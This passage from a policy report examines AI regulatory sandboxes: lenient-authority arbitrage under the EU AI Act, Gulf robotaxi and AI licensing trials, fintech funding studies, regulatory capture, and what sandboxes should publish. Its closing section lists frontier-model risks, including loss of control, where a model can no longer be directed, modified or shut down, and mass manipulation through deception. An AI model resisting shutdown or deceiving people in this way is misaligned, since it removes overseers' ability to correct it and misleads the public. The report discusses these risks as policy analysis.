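Ahern worries that the 27 EU countries will interpret the AI Act differently. The Act applies to almost every sector and consists largely of broad principles, so authorities have to decide what it requires of each product. If they decide differently, companies could look for the authority with the most lenient interpretation, which she calls sandbox arbitrage. Marcelin adds that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, so companies might seek out a less demanding one even if no country intended to be lenient.

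For the start-up with software that ranks job applicants, one authority might accept a bias check that compares men and women. Another might also want results by ethnicity, and by sex and ethnicity together, which Fairly measured for MIND Interview in Singapore. The second check costs more and is more likely to find a problem, so a start-up in a hurry would prefer the first authority.

The recitals don't require a provider to apply to the authority in its own country. Any provider covered by the Act should be able to apply, and a small company gets priority if it has an office or branch anywhere in the EU. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, so the most lenient sandbox would offer an easier way to get that protection as well as a favourable report.

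The November regulation addresses this concern more firmly than the draft did. Authorities were supposed to take common templates into account under the draft, but they should now apply the templates adopted by the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents all member states. They may adjust these templates only where strictly necessary. The 2026 amendments had also required the Commission's common rules to cover coordination between authorities, according to the text of Article 58 published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology.

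Common templates should make it harder for an authority to skip a subject, but they can't ensure that two authorities reach the same conclusion about it. In AESIA's risk management example, the same database leak would be approved or rejected depending on whether the company set its limit at 12 or at 4. An authority that accepted the higher limit could fill in every part of a common template and still be much more lenient than another authority.

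The regulation also aims for mutual recognition of results, which could make the problem worse. It saves companies from repeating the work in each country, but it also means that authorities elsewhere give weight to a lenient authority's report. The recitals mention no procedure for one authority to challenge another's interpretation before the exit report is final.

Choosing a lenient authority would have limited benefit for a company, because a notified body or an inspector in another country could still find that the product breaks the rules. If the product needs an outside assessment, a report from a strict and respected authority might be worth more. Arbitrage seems more likely where the provider assesses its own system, because no notified body will question the result before the product goes on sale.

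Ahern is also concerned that companies may find the sandboxes unattractive. Taking part is voluntary, it could expose their secrets, and the rules aren't relaxed for them. They could instead follow a harmonised standard and get the presumption of conformity, which a sandbox can't give. If she is right, few companies will compare sandboxes, and a lack of applicants may be a bigger problem than leniency. An authority short of applicants also has a reason to become less demanding.

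She wants stronger EU leadership, so that companies get consistent answers to the main questions about compliance, but she would keep the national sandboxes rather than replace them with a central one. Publishing exit reports would help. The recitals ask authorities to choose, if possible, a language that many companies in other countries understand, so a start-up in Lisbon could read what officials in Warsaw had told a competitor, and officials in both cities would be more likely to notice when they disagreed. But companies must agree to publication, and one that had picked a sandbox for its leniency would have little reason to do so.

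## What have AI sandboxes in the Gulf states tested?

Unlike the authorities that run AI Act sandboxes, the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can give an AI project a temporary licence and exempt it from federal laws that would block it. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all let AI drive passengers through city traffic, a far riskier live test than TORTUS AI's parallel copy of its note-taker. However, they have announced much more about these trials than they have reported of the results.

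| Programme | What participants get | AI participants | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, RegLab | Temporary licence, with exemptions from federal law where needed | A self-driving vehicle project, company not named | Unclear |
| Abu Dhabi, Integrated Transport Centre | Staged road tests, then an operating permit | WeRide, AutoGo–K2 | Commercial permits |
| Dubai, Roads and Transport Authority | Staged road tests, then commercial operation | WeRide, Apollo Go, Pony.ai | Commercial service by the first two |
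| Saudi Arabia, Transport General Authority | Supervised tests, then a permit | WeRide | Completed the sandbox and a public pilot |
| Saudi Arabia, communications regulator | Help with launching a product and meeting the rules | Eight products, including Baseer and Experia | Completed the programme |
| Saudi Arabia, National eLearning Center | Tests in real classrooms | 41 learning tools | Three cohorts so far |
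| Qatar, Ministry of Transport | Staged road tests | Robotaxis run with the transport company Mowasalat | Now driving with nobody at the wheel |

### A licence where there is no law

RegLab's powers come from two legal texts. One of them, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* (2018), allows the Cabinet to license a project that uses AI or another new technology if the country has no legislation to regulate it. The licence is meant to help the government prepare that legislation. In the meantime, the Cabinet may exempt the project from any federal law, but only as far as the project requires.

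The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019 Organizing the Issuance of Temporary Licenses* (2019) sets out the application procedure. An applicant must show that its project is feasible and that it has experience in the field. It must also study the project's likely effects, identify the risks and explain how it will manage them. If RegLab approves, it sends the Cabinet a recommendation that includes the views of the government bodies concerned and lists the federal laws from which the project needs an exemption. Officials therefore have to decide before the trial starts which rules to lift.

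The company must obey every other law, and it alone is responsible for harm to third parties. A pedestrian hurt by a licensed vehicle would still have a claim against the company, just as a job applicant harmed in an AI Act sandbox would. RegLab can also demand financial or other guarantees for risky projects.

RegLab sets the length of each licence and the grounds for ending it. The resolution has no procedure for turning a temporary licence into a permanent one, so the most obvious way for a company to carry on afterwards is under a new law or permit. RegLab must keep records of applications, but the resolution does not require it to publish the licences, their conditions or the results.

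The UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE* lists licences for electric cargo aircraft, delivery aircraft for UPS, fractional bonds, a health data repository with a disease registry, and self-driving vehicles. Of these, only the self-driving vehicles are clearly AI products. In its second phase, the health repository was to support studies using AI, but the list omits what the licence allowed the health ministry to do.

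The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks sandboxes, distinguishes sandboxes about AI from those that merely include it. Its *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts both kinds in its total of 90 AI sandboxes worldwide. RegLab and several other Gulf programmes belong to the second kind.

It is less clear whether the UAE's sandboxes have tested AI. The government's overview describes four but names no participants. Two are for finance. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own regulator, lets fintech firms test products without meeting all the usual requirements, and the Dubai Financial Services Authority issues a special testing licence. The other two cover telecoms and insurance.

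### WeRide's route to a commercial permit

The best documented case is WeRide, a Chinese developer of self-driving vehicles. In July 2023 the Cabinet approved a preliminary national licence for the company, the first of its kind (Nagraj, 2023, *UAE pushes ahead with autonomous vehicle adoption*). According to WeRide, the licence covered every type of self-driving vehicle on public roads across the country, but each emirate still had to give its own approval. Because the Cabinet approved the licence, it probably rests on the 2018 decree. The announcements don't mention which federal laws, if any, the Cabinet lifted for WeRide.

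Abu Dhabi's Integrated Transport Centre (ITC), the emirate's transport regulator, handled the next stage with RegLab and a committee chaired by the interior ministry. WeRide began tests with no human operator in the second quarter of 2025 and received its commercial permit on 31 October. The ITC's *Abu Dhabi Becomes the First City in the Region* (2025) announced this permit and a second for AutoGo–K2, which works with Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Both permits cover Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human help but only in certain areas or conditions.

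AutoGo–K2 moved much faster. It started on Yas Island in mid-July 2025 with a safety officer in the car, then moved the supervisor to the passenger seat, and then took the supervisor out. By the end of September, about 11 weeks after it started, it had ITC's approval to run without a supervisor in the car.

ITC tested the vehicles' performance, sensors and reactions to real traffic, and concluded that both companies had met all its safety requirements. The announcement doesn't list those requirements or the pass marks. ITC also monitors the vehicles live on a platform that immediately logs incidents and violations, so ITC should have most of the figures an outsider would need to judge their safety.

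### How much do the kilometres prove?

By October 2025, WeRide's vehicles had driven more than 800,000 kilometres in Abu Dhabi, and AutoGo–K2's had driven more than 100,000. ITC called WeRide's record a strong indicator that the company was ready, but gave no crash figures for either fleet.

If AutoGo–K2 had no crashes in 100,000 kilometres, its true crash rate could still be as high as about one per 33,000 kilometres, by the same reasoning that applied to SmartGuideline's 436 medical questions. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would crash roughly every two years. If WeRide had no crashes, its rate could still be as high as about one per 270,000 kilometres. The true rates may be far lower, but the trials were too short to show it, and deadly crashes are too rare for trials of this size to measure.

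A safety officer in the car makes the figures harder to interpret, because the officer can prevent a crash by grabbing the wheel in time. ITC also didn't publish how often the officers had to step in, or whether this happened less often as the tests went on, which would be the most useful information.

### Has the licence led to a law?

The UAE issued a traffic law on 30 September 2024, 14 months after WeRide got its national licence. It was the first federal law to provide expressly for self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). But it left the rules on inspecting, licensing and testing them to a later Cabinet decision, which Bracewell was still awaiting in August 2026.

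That timing fits RegLab's purpose, but it doesn't show that officials used anything they learned from WeRide's vehicles. WeRide now operates commercially under a permit from Abu Dhabi, and it's unclear from the announcements whether the Cabinet extended the 2023 national licence, replaced it or let it run out. Once the Cabinet issues its decision, a law will cover driverless cars, so there may be no legal ground for granting another temporary licence of this kind.

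### Trips and satisfaction in Dubai and Qatar

Dubai passed its own law on autonomous vehicles in 2023, partly to attract investment, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai*. Detailed rules followed in November 2025. Bracewell explains that a company needs a certificate of successful road trials elsewhere and must then test its vehicles in Dubai to show that they are safe in the local climate. It must share the trial data with the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) and fix any problems to the RTA's satisfaction. Operators must also record faults and accidents, and can't alter or delete the records without permission.

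WeRide's Dubai taxis still had a specialist driver on board in December 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches pilot autonomous robotaxi service*. The RTA later opened a commercial service with WeRide and Apollo Go, starting with 100 taxis in two coastal neighbourhoods. Dubai Media Office's launch announcement, *RTA Launches Autonomous Taxi Services via Uber and Apollo Go*, cites 150 million kilometres of safe driving by "the operator's fleet" in cities around the world, but doesn't specify which of the two operators or define "safe".

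In August 2026, Dubai Media Office's *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 m km, 97% satisfaction* reported the RTA's own figures of more than 4 million kilometres driven and 7,613 passenger trips. That is over 500 kilometres per trip, so the cars must have done most of their driving without passengers. The service had 48 active vehicles and made about 50 trips a day, or roughly one per vehicle. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide's cars were making up to 20 trips each in a 12-hour shift.

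Tests with empty cars can show how the software handles traffic, but not what happens when a passenger opens a door into a cycle lane or wants to get out early. The 97% satisfaction rate is weak evidence of safety, because a passenger can enjoy a smooth ride without knowing how close the car came to hitting something. The announcement includes no crash or intervention figures.

Qatar's transport ministry reported a 94% success rate over 2,500 trips in the first phase of its robotaxi trials, which began in August 2025 (Elmazaty, 2026, *Qatar advances driverless robotaxi trials after achieving 94% success rate*). The ministry then removed the safety driver. The cars now follow pre-approved routes, and staff monitor them remotely.

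A 94% success rate means that about 150 trips failed, but the ministry official who gave the figure didn't define success. Removing the driver may have been reasonable if the failures were cancelled bookings or late arrivals, but it would be alarming if the safety driver had prevented a crash in even a few of them.

### Saudi Arabia rehearses its rules

Saudi Arabia's transport regulator used its sandbox to apply new rules early, whereas the UAE uses a temporary licence where rules are missing. To get permission for a pilot, companies in Saudi Arabia had to comply with the kingdom's technical regulations for driverless vehicles before those regulations were due to take effect in April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles in Saudi Arabia* (2026). They also had to go through a sandbox with supervised tests, self-assessments and checks of the technology.

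Truck & Fleet Middle East reports that WeRide was the first company to complete this sandbox, which included evaluations by several agencies. WeRide received a permit and carried passengers in Riyadh with Uber and a local partner, AiDriver. The cars served the airport, major highways and parts of the city centre. The regulator required direct supervision, and WeRide says a safety officer stayed on board. In late October 2025 the regulator declared the pilot a success, with more than 1,000 users. That figure indicates interest in the service but doesn't measure its safety.

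By June 2026 Saudi Arabia had also amended its traffic law to specify who is responsible for obeying it when a car has no driver, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Officials could have learned only a limited amount about that question from a trial with a safety officer on board.

### Other Saudi sandboxes

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) names more AI products than any other Gulf regulator covered here. Its page *Emerging Technologies Regulatory Sandbox* lists 23 products that completed the sandbox's first two cohorts and labels eight of them as AI. These include Baseer and Thalol, which use computer vision; Labeah, which recognises speech; and Experia, which combines generative AI with retrieval, as SmartGuideline did in Britain.

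Applicants needed a finished product, a testing plan and an intention to launch or expand in Saudi Arabia. CST promises a faster launch, new partnerships and help meeting the rules, but mentions no exemption or temporary licence. It also reports no findings, so "completed their participation" could mean that a product passed demanding tests or only that the company stayed until the end.

The Saudi central bank, SAMA, runs the sandbox closest to the UAE's model. It accepts only business models that have no existing route to a licence, and SAMA can grant exemptions during the test. A company first has up to 120 days to show that it is ready. According to SAMA's *Regulatory Sandbox Lifecycle*, the company then gets temporary permission and tests its product for six to 12 months.

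SAMA's sandbox also has the clearest exit figures of the Gulf programmes. By June 2023 SAMA had admitted 45 companies and fully licensed 18 of them, according to Arab News' *Saudi Central Bank grants open banking certifications to 2 fintech firms* (2023). The other 27 may have failed, withdrawn or still been testing, so 18 out of 45 isn't a pass rate. SAMA (2025) counted 25 companies in the sandbox in September 2025 and described the two newest as supply chain finance businesses, without mentioning AI. The figures show that temporary permission can lead to a full licence in Saudi Arabia, but they don't show that this has happened for an AI product.

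The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) opened a data and privacy sandbox in February 2023. According to DataGuidance (2023), it offered guidance to small companies working on advertising, compliance and privacy technology. It therefore sounds more like the ICO's sandbox than RegLab.

SDAIA also helps with a sandbox for AI in education, which the National eLearning Center leads. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Promotes Responsible AI Innovation in Education Through AI Sandbox Initiative* says SDAIA evaluates projects and advises the teams. Middle East AI News' *SDAIA's digital learning sandbox earns World Bank recognition* reports that the programme has had 652 submissions and 2,884 participants in training and other activities since late 2024. Ismail (2026), in *World Bank highlights Saudi AI Education Sandbox after reaching 6,300 beneficiaries*, also counts 41 AI learning tools and eight research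 studies.

The World Bank has published a favourable study of the programme. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank*, the study praises the programme for combining experiments with training and governance. These reports don't mention any rule being tested, so this may be more of a development programme than a regulatory sandbox. The counts also don't show whether pupils learned more with the tools than without them, and any evidence of that would have to come from the research studies.

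### What a permit can tell outsiders

None of the Gulf announcements comes with an exit report like those from Norway. Still, ITC's decision to permit driverless cars with no safety officer on board is some evidence that the tests went well. ITC saw data that the public didn't, and a serious crash would embarrass a city that wants to be known for this technology.

But the same governments want the companies to succeed. Dubai aims to make a quarter of all trips autonomous by 2030, and the RTA presented its commercial launch as proof that the city is an ideal place for global self-driving companies to expand. CST's stated aims include increasing investment. An authority with such goals may apply lower standards, and outsiders can't check without the test results. The announcements name the companies that got through but not those that failed or withdrew, so readers may learn little from them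 about how hard the tests were.

Commercial secrecy could explain some of the silence, although the authorities don't cite it in these announcements. The Datasphere Initiative found that worries about confidentiality and intellectual property often deter companies from joining sandboxes, and it advises authorities to publish what they can while protecting both. In an earlier report, *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), it warned that a lack of public reporting can undermine trust.

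Within those limits, ITC or the RTA could still publish plenty of data on driverless cars without revealing how a company's software works. The data could include the number of crashes, the number of times a safety officer took over, and the distance driven with and without an officer.

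## Do sandboxes work, and do they compromise the regulator?

A company may count a sandbox project as a success if it launches sooner, raises money more easily or learns in time that its plan is unlawful. The regulator hopes to learn how to improve its guidance and enforcement. The public benefits only if products are safer, fairer or more useful than they would otherwise have been. These aims can conflict, since a start-up could use its place in a sandbox to attract investors for a product that later harms its customers.

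The evidence is best for companies, though it comes from fintech. It is thinner for regulators and almost absent for the public.

### Few applicants get in

Most applicants to the AI sandboxes with published figures were turned away.

| Programme | Applications | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, ICO, first round (2019) | 64 | 10 | 16% |
| Norway, first round (January 2021) | 25 | 4 | 16% |
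| Norway, second round (September 2021) | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Norway, third round (March 2022) | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Norway, fourth round (February 2023) | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Spain (2025) | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| UK, AI Airlock, phase 2 (2025) | 51 | 7 | 14% |

The Airlock's pilot reportedly drew 36 applications, and four products completed it, or one in nine.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how strict each authority was. Norway's rose because applications fell from 25 to six, which Datatilsynet attributed partly to less publicity, according to the consultancy Agenda Kaupang's evaluation of the sandbox, *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023).

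Comparing participants with other firms is misleading because regulators select the participants, and the comparison can overstate or understate a sandbox's effect. The FCA looks for genuine innovation and a well-developed testing plan in applicants to its fintech sandbox, and firms with both would probably do better than average without any help. Datatilsynet looks for projects that involve legal uncertainty, so its participants might launch fewer products than other firms even if the sandbox helped all of them.

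Rejected applicants aren't a clean comparison group either. In Norway's first two rounds, many applicants asked about the legal basis for using personal data, while Datatilsynet was more interested in other topics. Some may have been rejected because of their question rather than their product.

### What happened to fintech firms' funding

The strongest causal evidence concerns the FCA's original sandbox, which admitted five cohorts of firms between November 2016 and April 2019. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares firms that had already entered with firms that entered later. Because the FCA selected both groups, the later firms' funding before they entered gives a rough idea of how much the earlier firms would have raised without the sandbox.

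The four economists followed 56 firms quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019. As a second test, they compared 54 of these firms with 158 fintechs that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, location, industry, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital, which the economists translate into $700,000 on an average deal. The probability that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by about 50%, or 3.1 percentage points on an average of 6.1%. A typical firm therefore went from raising money in about six quarters out of 100 to about nine.

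The 15% is harder to interpret. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the size of the percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. The change in probability doesn't depend on the unit.

The extra funding came soon after entry and faded within about two years. Cornelli and colleagues think acceptance itself reassured investors, because the funding would have come later if investors had gradually discovered each firm's quality. Smaller and younger firms gained most, and more of the money came from new and foreign investors, who knew the firms least. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the FCA's guidance also helped. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr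 and colleagues, 2024), the published version, adds that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same sandbox in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and found no such gain. They matched each participant with one similar high-growth start-up. Participants had more employees than their matches and were more likely to raise money, but they did no better after entering than before. The researchers concluded that the sandbox was better at picking strong firms than at improving them. They suggest that the two studies' results may differ partly because the studies adjust for company characteristics differently.

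The two studies' results may be more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that the chance of raising money in a quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry. But their fundraising sample had only 38 participants, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about six. The 3.1-point rise in the other study is well within that range. An effect on funding therefore seems plausible but isn't firmly established.

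Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a start-up entered, more high-growth companies appeared in its industry, and more of them raised money after a year. Competitors may have learned from the participant how the FCA would treat a new kind of product. Alternatively, the FCA may have tended to admit firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

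### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The fintech sandbox gave firms a restricted authorisation and help towards a full one, which an investor could reasonably see as removing a major obstacle. Most AI sandboxes have no licence to give. Investors may even learn from a Norwegian exit report that the company has no clear right to use its training data.

Many participants in AI sandboxes, such as NAV, a police college and Airbus, also don't raise venture capital, so funding rounds are a meaningless measure for them. The result is more relevant to the Airlock, where micro and small enterprises submitted 76% of the phase 2 applications. The MHRA's examination of a small medical AI company's plans may well reassure investors, although nobody has tested this.

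One cohort is too small to test it. Suppose seven start-ups had the same average chance of raising money as the fintech firms. Over two years, they would have a combined total of between three and four quarters in which a firm raised money without the sandbox, and about five with it. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

### What participants told the evaluators

Evaluators of AI sandboxes have mostly relied on interviews. Datatilsynet commissioned Agenda Kaupang to find out whether its sandbox had the intended effects, including effects that would not have happened without it. The consultants held 25 interviews or conversations, six with project participants, 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, two with Datatilsynet and four with the ministries that paid for the sandbox. They also read project documents.

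Participants rated the effect on their own work as very high. They valued having a critical discussion partner with legal expertise, and the consultants thought participants were unlikely to have gained the same benefits elsewhere. A law firm could have given some of the legal advice but would not have connected them with other projects facing the same problems.

The consultants were less impressed by the sandbox's effect on non-participants, which they found difficult to measure and thought could have been greater. They wanted more technical expertise in the sandbox, faster approval of exit reports, and enough technical depth in those reports for AI developers to use them. They also recommended that Datatilsynet measure the effect of its communication as well as the amount.

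This is useful advice, but the evaluation had no comparison group, so the claim that participants would have done worse elsewhere is a judgement. The consultants also did not assess cost-effectiveness, so they couldn't say whether Datatilsynet would have helped more organisations by spending the same money on ordinary guidance.

The MHRA hired the research agency Woodnewton to evaluate phase 2 of the Airlock. Woodnewton interviewed the groups involved, observed some of the activities, ran a survey, and collected the views of patients and the programme's own staff. According to the MHRA's summary, people were consistently very satisfied, particularly with the open discussion between companies and regulators.

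Some participants also complained that the workshops were too theoretical, unevenly run or dominated by people who knew the regulations best. Phase 2 gave companies about six months, but the Airlock's technical experts thought testing alone should take six to 12 months. Participants also wanted less paperwork and more people with technical AI skills, and warned that the programme's credibility would depend on whether its findings led to guidance.

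The summary doesn't report how many people answered the survey or how their answers were distributed, so readers can't tell how common the praise or the complaints were. Participants in both countries had also received months of free help from an authority they may have to deal with again, which could have made them generous. Although interviews work well for finding out that a workshop was badly run, they are a poor way to find out whether a company now complies better with the law.

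The Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* argues that sandboxes can make a difference, depending on their goals, regulators and participants. The evidence so far is consistent with that claim, but also with many sandboxes having failed.

### No measured effect on the public

None of these evaluations measured whether the public was better off. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Agenda Kaupang concluded that Norway's sandbox helps society by spreading knowledge and keeping AI development within responsible limits, but it did not examine how any product affected its users. Woodnewton asked patients for their views but did not ask whether their care had improved.

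The evidence gap is just as wide for fintech sandboxes after ten years. *Regulatory sandboxes*, a 2025 review by the American law professor Hilary Allen, finds that the available research shows benefits for participating firms but not whether their innovations helped anyone else. The FCA's own review in 2017 was favourable about consumer protection, partly because the FCA had designed special safeguards with each firm, but the existence of those safeguards doesn't show that they worked.

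The closest thing to evidence on how sandboxes affect consumers is discouraging. Allen cites research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, on Canadian regulators that let crypto trading platforms operate under special terms. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities or had already caused consumers serious, public harm. Crypto trading is very different from hospital software, and AI sandboxes rarely relax the rules, so his finding is little more than a warning for AI sandboxes.

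Measuring benefits to the public would be difficult but possible. For a tool like TORTUS, researchers could compare the number of errors in finished patient records at clinics that use the version with the new guardrails and at similar clinics that use the old one.

### Can a partner still enforce the law?

Norway's officials described the sandbox to Paul and Åm as a new way of working. They used to keep some distance from organisations that asked for advice, but in the sandbox they look for solutions together with the participant. They insist that a project is not a compliance check. According to Agenda Kaupang, under the sandbox's framework Datatilsynet does not intend to take corrective action against participants during their project.

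Officials who have spent months helping a company may become reluctant to punish it. Paul and Åm suggest that regular dialogue could reduce the authority's critical distance, and that the need for trust could tempt officials to tone down their legal concerns in public. The concern is well known in Norway, where DFØ's government-commissioned evaluation of Datatilsynet as a whole is titled *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund* ("Both watchdog and guide dog", 2024).

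Officials replied that the two roles support each other, because someone who has seen how an AI project handles data knows what to ask at the next inspection. This makes sense, but they gave no example of it happening. Datatilsynet's unwelcome published conclusions about NAV and PrevBot are better evidence for their view, since they show that it still criticised the plans of participants it was helping. Datatilsynet also has a reputation for strictness, having banned Norway's contact-tracing app in 2020, but the ban came before the first sandbox projects, so it isn't evidence that the authority stayed strict afterwards.

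Three interviews with officials can't settle the matter. A better test would be to compare how Datatilsynet handles complaints about former participants with how it handles similar complaints about other organisations. If it were consistently milder with former participants, that would be concerning, unless their violations were less serious.

Separating sandbox staff from inspectors could reduce the risk. Agenda Kaupang noted that case officers who normally carry out inspections found it hard to adapt to the sandbox, and recommended using permanent, experienced project managers to improve how projects were run. This would also mean that fewer officials had to advise a company and later investigate it, but inspectors would learn less from the sandbox.

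### Staff taken from casework

Datatilsynet had 68 employees in 2023, equivalent to about 57 full-time posts. It received more than 4,200 new cases that year and carried out 119 inspections. A typical sandbox project takes about half of a project manager's time and involves two other specialists. If each specialist gave a quarter of their time, four simultaneous projects would occupy about four full-time posts, or 7% of the authority's total.

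One official told Paul and Åm that the authority should take enforcement action in some cases but had to hold back because of the sandbox. People whose complaints are handled later as a result bear part of the burden but have no say in the choice.

The government funds the sandbox separately. Norway's digitalisation ministry lists 7 million kroner from five ministries for 2023. Agenda Kaupang thought such funding made up for the staff the sandbox borrowed. It may cover the cost, but a small authority can't immediately hire someone with ten years' experience of privacy cases.

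Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser on financial inclusion and a Cambridge research centre, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their fintech sandboxes would need. Britain has budgeted £1.2 million a year for the Airlock from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). That would be about £170,000 per product if the Airlock took seven a year.

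The same 2019 report concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test, often more cheaply through an advice office. This criticism applies less to the privacy sandboxes in Norway and Britain, which consist mostly of advice, but even there a participant may not need months of attention. That much attention seems easy to justify for a question like Yoti's, which led to changed guidance for everyone, but a phone call is probably enough for a company with an ordinary compliance problem.

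### Learning from companies without adopting their views

An authority that gets most of its information about a technology from the companies selling it may gradually come to see the issues as they do. Allen calls this cognitive capture, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith. She thinks a sandbox makes it more likely because the authority has chosen the company, wants it to succeed and may not understand the technology well enough to challenge what it hears.

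Some features of the AI sandboxes fit this description. The companies in the Airlock ran the tests and wrote the case studies that inform the MHRA's recommendations. In Norway, Datatilsynet advised the AVT schools project to seek the legal change it needed.

Sandboxes also give officials a skewed picture of the market. As Allen points out, officials don't hear from firms that designed their products to comply from the start and don't need help, or from firms that deny the law applies to them. The second group may include the companies an enforcer most needs to understand.

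Still, a sandbox is only useful to a regulator that is willing to change its mind after talking to companies. When Yoti persuaded the ICO that its guidance on biometric data was wrong, the ICO published its reasoning, so privacy groups could read it and object. Involving other people during a project can also help. The Airlock's workshops included patient representatives, clinicians, academics and other regulators, although some participants felt that regulatory experts dominated. Norway's equality ombud is in an outside group that advises Datatilsynet on which projects would benefit society.

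Technical staff are probably the most important protection, because someone who can rerun a company's test doesn't have to take its word for the result. Evaluators in Norway and Britain recommended more technical staff. An authority could also ask outsiders to comment before it turns a conclusion from one company's project into guidance for everyone.

### An advantage for those who get in

The funding studies partly support the complaint that sandboxes distort competition. If investors treat admission as a stamp of approval, a firm that narrowly misses admission may lose investment to a rival that is no better. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* lists distorted competition as one of three possible drawbacks. The others are that customers and investors may find it hard to tell reliable products from ones the government is propping up, and that companies and regulators may start trading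 favours.

It recommends broad entry criteria so that as many qualified firms as possible can join. Broad entry would suit a scheme that offers every participant the same standard exemption, but it is much less practical for the AI sandboxes, where each project takes up several officials for months. With such criteria, Norway would have needed to run 25 projects in its first round instead of four.

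Publishing the authority's answers to participants is a more realistic remedy, because it gives competitors much of the legal benefit without a place in the sandbox. Participants will still have the advantage of personal contact and publicity. Authorities can limit that advantage by stating clearly that admission is not an endorsement and by objecting when a company advertises it as one.

### After the project ends

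Datatilsynet does no further work on a finished project, and one official told Paul and Åm that the authority was unlikely to return for an enforcement action, given how few inspections it can carry out. So if a participant ignores the advice, the authority may never find out.

Agenda Kaupang had already raised this weakness in May 2023, when it recommended that Datatilsynet consider how to follow up on the need for new rules during and after projects. More than a year later, officials still described the lack of follow-up as a serious limit on the sandbox's impact.

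Regulators have reasons to end special supervision when participants leave a sandbox. A company might hesitate to join if it expected years of special scrutiny, and officials need the time for new projects. But Allen reports Sarro's finding that Canadian regulators kept supervising crypto platforms under special sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left.

A short questionnaire after one year and again after three would avoid both problems. It would cost very little and wouldn't change which rules apply. Authorities could make answering it a condition of admission, because companies have little reason to report a failure once they no longer need the regulator's help.

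### What a sandbox would have to publish

An outsider who wanted to judge a sandbox's effect would need a record that begins before the first workshop. It should include:

- every application, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting it
- what the company planned to do, and what it believed the law required, before it received any advice
- the tests that the parties agreed on, including the pass marks
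- the results, along with any tests that failed or that nobody completed
- the hours that officials and the company spent
- what happened to the product one and three years later, including incidents and complaints
- any guidance, inspection or proposal for new law that drew on the project

Writing down a company's plans at the start matters because people remember events differently once they know the outcome. Good With's decision to drop voice recordings is convincing evidence that the sandbox had an effect because the company's earlier plan was on record.

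The record also has to show why a product did not launch. When a company abandons an unlawful product early, the sandbox has saved it money and may have protected the public. But the sandbox has failed if the company withdraws because officials took too long. Counting launches would hide this difference and reward an authority for picking safe projects.

Companies will object to publishing some of this. An authority could still release totals for each cohort and describe failures without naming the company, though in a cohort of seven, competitors may guess which company it was. The authority could also wait a year or two to publish the details, or give researchers confidential access to the full record.

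To estimate the sandbox's effect, researchers would also need a fair comparison group. Spain's limit of two systems per sector might have created one, because it excluded some applicants, such as Galicia's health service, that had scored higher than others that got in. The later progress of these excluded applicants would be a reasonable guide to what participants might have achieved without the sandbox. An authority with too many good applicants could get a better comparison by filling some of its places by lottery.

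No single country has enough participants for this, but the EU might. If each of the 27 member states ran a sandbox with five participants a year, the EU would have 135 cases annually, more than the 118 firms the FCA admitted in its first five cohorts. Researchers could combine those cases only if the authorities recorded the same information in the same way, so the common templates for AI Act sandboxes would be a good place to require consistent records.

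## Have sandboxes examined the risks of frontier models?

Some of the dangers that worry governments most come from the abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They would exist even if every hospital tool and bank chatbot worked perfectly. As far as the published record shows, none of the 56 projects in four well-documented sandbox programmes tested a model for these dangers, although a few ran into problems that began in the model.

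### The four risks

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks:

- helping people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for example by making the work much easier for a novice
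- enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers who follow the code must always assess these four risks, along with any others they identify.

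The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers much the same four risks in a review of evidence that governments requested after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Bengio also chaired one of the code's working groups, so the agreement is not fully independent.

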